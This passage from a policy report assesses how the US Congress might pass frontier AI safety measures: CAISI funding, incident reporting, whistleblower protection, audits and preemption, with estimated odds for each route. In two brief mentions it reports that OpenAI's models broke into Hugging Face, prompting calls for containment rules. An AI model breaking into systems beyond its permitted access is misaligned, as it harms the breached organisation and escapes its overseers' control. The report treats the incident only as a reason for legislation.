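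More than four years after the law passed, companies still had no duty to report under it. Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it (Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). In August 2025, CISA delayed the final rule until May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). It then planned public meetings for the spring but had to cancel them when Homeland Security's funding lapsed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). On 10 November, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the White House was still reviewing the rule.

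Much of the delay comes from the law's breadth. Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law covers, and CISA's proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Companies have disputed who must report, what counts as an incident and how the rule fits with other reporting laws. If Congress passed an AI reporting law in December 2027 and the agency took as long, companies would still not have to report in August 2032.

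An AI law could avoid most of this, because a threshold based on computing power would cover perhaps a dozen companies. Congress could also define the incidents in the law itself and make the duty start on a fixed date. California and New York have already written usable definitions.

Such a rider wouldn't count as a comprehensive statute in this report's estimates. It would have a regulator and some enforcement, but a duty to report failures after they happen doesn't require a company to make its models safer.

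### The cosmetics safety law

The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act, which Congress attached to the December 2022 funding package, came closer to real safety regulation. Since 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been able to act against dangerous cosmetics, but it couldn't order a recall. The new law lets the FDA order recalls and requires manufacturers to register their factories, keep evidence that their products are safe, and report serious injuries within 15 business days. A law with equivalent provisions for frontier AI would meet the first three conditions of the four-part test.

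Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, had introduced an earlier version in 2015. Large manufacturers came to support reform, partly because the final law overrides some state rules, though it leaves states free to ban ingredients. This narrow override resembles the one in the July FRONTIER Act, and reaching agreement on it took seven years.

In 2022 a Senate committee put the cosmetics measure in the same bill as the VALID Act, which would have given the FDA more power over laboratory tests. Medical laboratories and universities fought VALID, and leaders left it out of the December package. A year-end package has room for only a few outside laws, and leaders prefer those whose opponents have already agreed to a compromise.

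The cosmetics law also shows why a statute should set its own start dates. The duty to report injuries needed no FDA rule and began on schedule in December 2023, but the FDA missed its December 2024 deadline to propose manufacturing standards.

Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency when the cyber and cosmetics laws passed, so neither shows what Trump would accept. Two laws from his first term are better evidence. In December 2019, a funding package raised the legal age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. A year later, another banned most surprise medical bills. Trump signed both while Democrats held the House, although each put duties on business.

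Trump has also derailed a package. In December 2024, shortly before he returned to office, congressional leaders agreed on a stopgap spending bill that contained the Take It Down Act and the limits on investment in China. Trump and Elon Musk attacked the deal, and Congress passed a much shorter bill without either measure.

### The fiscal 2027 bills and the next deadline

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and Congress has been using a stopgap that expires on 11 December. In May, the House committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its $77.3 billion Commerce, Justice and science bill. The Senate committee's version totals $81.1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) didn't release its last five bills until 16 November.

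Leaders disagree about what to do next. Senate leaders want one large package that combines government funding with the defence bill, a farm bill and possibly health care measures, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). Thune said the Senate had no time to pass them separately. On 8 December House appropriators released a smaller measure that would provide full-year funding for only two of the twelve spending bills and fund everything else until 19 March 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) presented it as a way to avoid a year-end omnibus.

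CAISI would probably stay near its present budget until then. A stopgap can include exceptions that let an agency spend more. The White House has asked for some, but the ones Trapnell (2026) lists in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* are for defence, missile defence and wildfires.

If the House plan passes, the new Democratic majorities will face a funding deadline within 11 weeks of taking office. That is too little time to negotiate a safety law but enough to increase CAISI's funding. Larger packages are more likely in December 2027 and after the November 2028 election.

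The next table gives estimated odds of adding two AI measures to a funding package by 3 January 2029. All the inputs are judgements, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | CAISI in law | AI incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders from both parties agree on a text | 60% | 30% |
| Congress passes at least one package that carries outside laws | 70% | 70% |
| Leaders include the measure | 45% | 40% |
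| The President accepts it | 95% | 80% |
| **Result** | **About 18%** | **About 7%** |

The odds for CAISI are lower than for the defence bill because Congress passes a defence bill every year but may fund the government with stopgap bills alone. Raising the chance of agreement on incident reporting to 60% would double that result, so work on the text before a crisis matters more than anything the sponsors could do in the final week.

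### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, which both chambers adopt and the President doesn't sign. It instructs committees to change taxes, spending or the debt limit by set amounts. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it.

The Byrd rule keeps non-budget policy out of reconciliation bills. A senator can challenge a provision that has no effect on the budget, or one whose effect is "merely incidental" to its main purpose. Senators can also challenge provisions outside the responsible committee's subject, changes to Social Security, and provisions that raise deficits in later years. The parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, judges each challenge, and it takes 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule.

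A large effect on the budget doesn't guarantee that a provision will qualify for reconciliation. In 2021 the parliamentarian rejected a $15 minimum wage, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The provision's main purpose was to change what private employers pay.

The treatment of insulin a year later shows more clearly what reconciliation allows. Democrats wanted to cap patients' costs at $35 a month, and they could do that for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, because Medicare spends federal money. The parliamentarian ruled against the same cap for private insurance, and a vote to keep it failed 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed.

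Most frontier safety duties resemble the private insurance cap. A requirement to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor costs companies money but hardly changes federal spending. Fines would bring in revenue, but a senator could easily argue that the revenue is incidental to the duty. The table applies the rule to several measures, and the last column is a judgement.

| Measure | Effect on the federal budget | Likely result |
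|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | None | Removed |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Small administrative costs | Removed |
| Government approval before release | Some fees and staff costs | Removed |
| Several years of money for CAISI | Direct spending | Allowed |
| Tax on large models that lack an outside audit | New revenue | Uncertain |

Congress could tax frontier models and exempt those that pass an audit. Democrats did something similar in 2022, when they used reconciliation to charge oil and gas companies for methane leaks above a threshold without forbidding the leaks. But a tax high enough to make every company get an audit would raise almost no money, so its effect on the budget would look incidental. A later Congress could also undo the tax by simple majority. Republicans postponed the methane charge to 2034 in their 2025 budget law.

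In 2025, the Senate parliamentarian allowed a ban on state AI laws that was written as a condition of federal money, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The larger problem is that a reconciliation bill still goes to the President. In January 2016 Barack Obama vetoed a Republican reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of his health care law, and the House voted 241 to 186 to override, far short of two-thirds. Democrats would be in the same position with Trump. Reconciliation would let them pass a bill without four Republican senators, but an AI bill that Trump was willing to sign would probably have those four votes already.

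Reconciliation therefore adds almost nothing to the odds of a comprehensive statute before 2029. It could still increase CAISI's funding if Trump and the Democrats agreed on a tax bill, since he has already asked for the increase.

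## Match each safety measure to a route that can carry it

Reconciliation can fund CAISI but can enact very little else. That leaves four ways to enact a safety measure by 3 January 2029: a comprehensive statute, a rider on the defence bill, a funding package, or a narrow bill that passes alone. Narrow bills tend to clear committee and then stall. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

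The table shows the estimated odds of each measure on each route. All the estimates are judgements. A measure counts only if it covers frontier developers in general, so a rule that covers only Pentagon suppliers doesn't count.

| Measure | Comprehensive statute | Defence bill | Funding package | Narrow bill alone | Any route | What would probably be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $20 million for CAISI in one year | – | – | 65% | – | 50–80% | Any promise of the same amount next year |
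| CAISI in law | 7% | 40% | 18% | 19% | 35–65% | Power to require tests |
| Incident reporting | 13% | 7% | 7% | 2% | 15–35% | Daily fines |
| Whistleblower protection | 8% | 15% | 6% | 5% | 15–35% | Cover for staff who don't work on federal contracts |
| Published safety frameworks | 13% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 5–30% | States' power to ask for more |
| Outside audits | 12% | 2% | 1% | Under 1% | 5–30% | A judgement on whether safeguards are good enough |
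| Emergency power to halt a model | 8% | 1% | 1% | Counts as a statute | 3–20% | Orders that last more than a few months |
| Mandatory government testing | 3% | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1–10% | The duty, leaving voluntary tests |
| Developer liability | 3% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 1–8% | A general right to sue |
| Limits on automated AI research | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0–4% | The limits, leaving a study |
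| Licensing | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0–2% | Nearly everything |

The first column is the 14% chance of a comprehensive statute multiplied by the share of likely statutes that would contain the measure. That share is 95% for frameworks and incident reports, 85% for audits, 60% for emergency powers and whistleblower protection, 50% for CAISI, 20% for testing and liability, and under 10% for research limits. The column also counts statutes passed as part of a larger bill.

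Each of the three largest figures in the defence column is the chance that negotiators seriously consider a measure, multiplied by the chance that it then survives in at least one of two bills. The calculation is 80% × 50% for CAISI, 50% × 30% for whistleblowers, and 35% × 20% for incident reports. The route columns don't add up to the total. CAISI's total would be 63% if the routes were independent, but the same senator can object on several routes, so about 50% seems fairer.

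### Measures that don't need a full statute

CAISI has the best odds because its bill imposes no requirements on companies and is already drafted. A version from the House Science Committee (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give the Commerce Department 60 days to set it up. It would do this by adding a section to the National AI Initiative Act, which became law as part of the fiscal 2021 defence bill.

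Incident reporting has support from Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into. He called for standardised disclosure in Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). An AI rider would probably copy the light enforcement of the cyber reporting law, and it might also drop the FRONTIER Act's regular summaries of risks from models that companies use only internally. Losing those summaries would matter because a company may run its most capable models for months before releasing them.

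Whistleblower protection is unusual because it puts a duty on companies without needing a new regulator. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has Republican and Democratic sponsors in both chambers, a worker punished for reporting an AI danger could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. The defence bill has carried similar rules before. The fiscal 2013 defence act protected employees of civilian federal contractors for a four-year trial, and Congress made the protection permanent in 2016.

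The obstacle is that opponents would ask for preemption in return. Transparency International U.S. (2025) joined a coalition letter that supported the act but insisted that Congress must never trade it for preemption. The protection has also been dropped once already. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* pointed out that the June draft of the Great American AI Act had a whistleblower title but the July FRONTIER Act did not.

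### Measures that depend on a full statute

Published frameworks and audits would cost the largest developers little. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a federal framework rule would raise the question of whether those state laws survive, and a rider on that subject would reopen the fight that kept preemption out of the 2025 defence bill. Audit requirements are also easy to weaken. Checking whether a company followed its own framework is far less contentious than judging whether the framework is adequate, so the requirement to judge adequacy is more likely to be dropped.

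The power to halt a model has better prospects than its severity suggests. The Trump administration tried to restrict two models in June under doubtful authority, so it might accept clear authority with limits attached. Companies might accept it too, if the limits were tight enough to prevent another such attempt. The House kill-switch bill would count as a comprehensive statute, so its chances belong in the first column.

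Testing under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be mandatory and demanding. The Department of Energy would attack each model with techniques at least as strong as those it expected real attackers to use, and would run blind evaluations where feasible, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would also ban companies from releasing a model, including as open source, without taking part. Congress would more likely fund the tests and leave out the ban. CAISI would then run similar tests on whichever models companies chose to share.

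Liability has supporters, but only narrow versions advance. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill closest to success is from Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, and the Senate passed it in January 2026 (listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). It would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who knowingly make or share them, but it mostly wouldn't cover the developer whose model produced the image.

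Only the SAFE AI Act directly limits automated AI research. Among the bills with more Republican support, the July FRONTIER Act comes closest. Its emergency orders could stop a company from using a model to build that model's successor, but they require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which may be hard to make while the research is going well. The House Science Committee added a study of autonomous research to the CAISI bill, and the study has perhaps a 30% chance of becoming law because it would pass or fail with that bill. Congress would pass a licensing requirement only after a disaster.

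### Design choices

Sponsors who can't get Congress to impose a requirement on developers can usually get it to order a study. The study's value depends on what happens afterward. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the final deadline, companies could no longer bury the untreated waste in landfills. The agency met the deadline, finishing the last major set of rules in May 1990. A law ordering a CAISI study could include a similar default. For example, if CAISI did not propose a reporting format within a year, developers would have to send it the reports they already file in California.

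Congress also has to choose how much detail to put in the statute and how much to leave to an agency. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute, because criteria written for current models will go out of date and the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wants more detail. Defense One reported that in August, after the Hugging Face breach, he told an audience that the bill assumed companies would contain their models and that he hoped to add explicit containment guidelines.

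An agency should write the test methods, because they change every few months. Congress should decide who has duties and from what date, because those rules change much less and leaving them to an agency delayed the cyber reporting law by years.

Provisions with expiry dates can lapse, even when their terms are long. The law on sharing cyber threat information had a ten-year term and lapsed during Rand Paul's 2025 dispute. The June AI draft would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but that would only have postponed the deadline. One-year provisions can last if Congress keeps renewing them, as it has done with its medical marijuana rider since December 2014.

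An expiry date on preemption works differently because the industry is the side that wants the provision renewed. For example, in 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. As that date approached, federal agencies prepared tougher rules, and in 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. If Congress had made that restriction on regulators permanent, the tobacco companies would have had little reason to bargain.

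The July FRONTIER Act has no such date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill's preemption is permanent and starts at once, while the market for outside verifiers will take years to develop. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also found that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency rules as compelled speech, the states could still be barred from writing their own. Adding one sentence that ties the two together would fix this.

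These details decide whether some supporters of regulation back a bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but net-negative as written because of its sweeping preemption. The draft would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner. A federal floor avoids all of these problems but seems to fall two votes short in the Senate.

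### An office created in one definition

Critics of the July FRONTIER Act complain that it barely creates the office meant to run it, and the text supports them. The bill gives nearly all of its work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the only provision that creates the post is a line in the list of definitions that directs the Secretary of Commerce to appoint this person (U.S. House of Representatives).

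The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of rules:

- what a safety framework must contain
- how the government licenses and oversees independent verifiers
- which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to trigger new disclosures.

The same official would license the verifiers, receive incident reports, keep a public register of developers and review the thresholds every two years. The bill authorises no budget or special hiring powers for this work, and it allows only limited fees. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, which the June draft had given most of these jobs, along with a budget and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

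In the bill's defence, Congress can add money through the annual spending bills, and the sponsors may have expected to fill in the office's details later. The other Under Secretaries of Commerce need Senate confirmation, so letting the Secretary appoint this one could save months. But the Secretary could leave the post empty or give it to someone with no interest in the work.

If the office were empty, the framework and audit duties would still begin on time, because the law sets their start dates, and the Secretary would keep the emergency powers. But the largest developers must hire a verifier only after the government has licensed one, so that duty would never start if nobody could issue licences. Preemption would still apply, so the states could not fill the gap with their own verification rules. The law would pass the four-part test for a comprehensive statute, but its strongest routine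 check would go unused.

Congress could reduce the risk by authorising a budget and giving the department a deadline for opening the office, as the CAISI bill does. It could also delay the override of state verification rules until the first verifier is licensed, which would give companies a reason to want the office to work.

### Small laws first, or one full statute

Supporters of regulation disagree about whether to accept small laws on CAISI and incident reporting now or hold out for a full one. Those who would accept them argue that small laws build capacity, because staff learn to test models, incident reports show what goes wrong, and a later Congress has an agency ready to enforce a stronger law. Those who would hold out argue that members who have voted for something called an AI safety law can tell voters they have dealt with the problem.

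Recent state experience favours the first view. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. By November 2026 his office had released next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Three weeks later, California lawmakers proposed stationing independent safety auditors inside AI companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit computing power (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). But these are still proposals, and neither state has a 60-vote rule like the US Senate's or a Republican governor.

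Congress's own record in other fields is more mixed.

| Subject | First law | What it did | Fuller law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rights | 1957 | Created a Civil Rights Commission and let the Justice Department sue | 1965 | 8 years |
| Air pollution | 1955 | Paid for research | 1970 | 15 years |
| Chemicals | 1976 | Gave an agency power that it could rarely use | 2016 | 40 years |
| Cigarettes | 1965 | Required a mild warning | 2009 | 44 years |
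| Online privacy | 1998 | Protected data about children under 13 | None | 28 years so far |

In the two quickest cases, the small law produced evidence that it wasn't enough. The Justice Department spent years suing over voting rights, one county at a time. When the Supreme Court upheld the Voting Rights Act in 1966, it noted that Black voter registration in Alabama had risen only from 14.2% to 19.4% between 1958 and 1964. Mass movements also pushed for change in both cases, with the Selma marches in 1965 and the first Earth Day in 1970, so the earlier laws weren't the only cause. But those laws gave officials years of data by the time public pressure peaked.

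The slow cases don't show that small laws stopped larger ones, because nobody knows how long Congress would have taken without the small laws. The tobacco industry might have blocked regulation by the Food and Drug Administration until 2009 anyway.

Holding out for a stronger law has failed before. In 1974 President Nixon proposed that employers should have to offer health insurance. Labour unions opposed a compromise, partly because they expected a bigger Democratic majority after that year's midterms. They got the majority, but Congress didn't pass a law on that scale until 2010. Supporters of a strong AI law who want to wait for a Democratic President in 2029 are making a similar bet.

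Suppose that passing the small measures would cut the chance of a full statute by January 2029 from 14% to 10%. They would still be worth passing if together they did more than 4% as much good as the statute, which seems likely. If they instead cut the chance over ten years from 60% to 40%, they would have to do at least 20% as much good, and legal status for CAISI alone probably wouldn't. These drops are invented, but they suggest that someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years should support the small measures, and that someone with longer to wait has more reason to hesitate.

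Sponsors can also try to do both at once. The June draft bundled several smaller bipartisan bills, including the one that would write CAISI into law, as DLA Piper noted, but the July bill left them out. Bundling helps the small measures only if the whole package passes, and with a 14% chance, it probably won't.

A small law can also make a full statute harder to pass if sponsors concede preemption to get it, because preemption is the main thing Democrats have to trade for a full statute. A whistleblower bill that passed with a permanent override of state laws would use up that concession, whereas a CAISI law or a reporting rule that leaves state laws alone would not. Supporters of a full statute therefore have good reason to accept small measures only if they contain no preemption.
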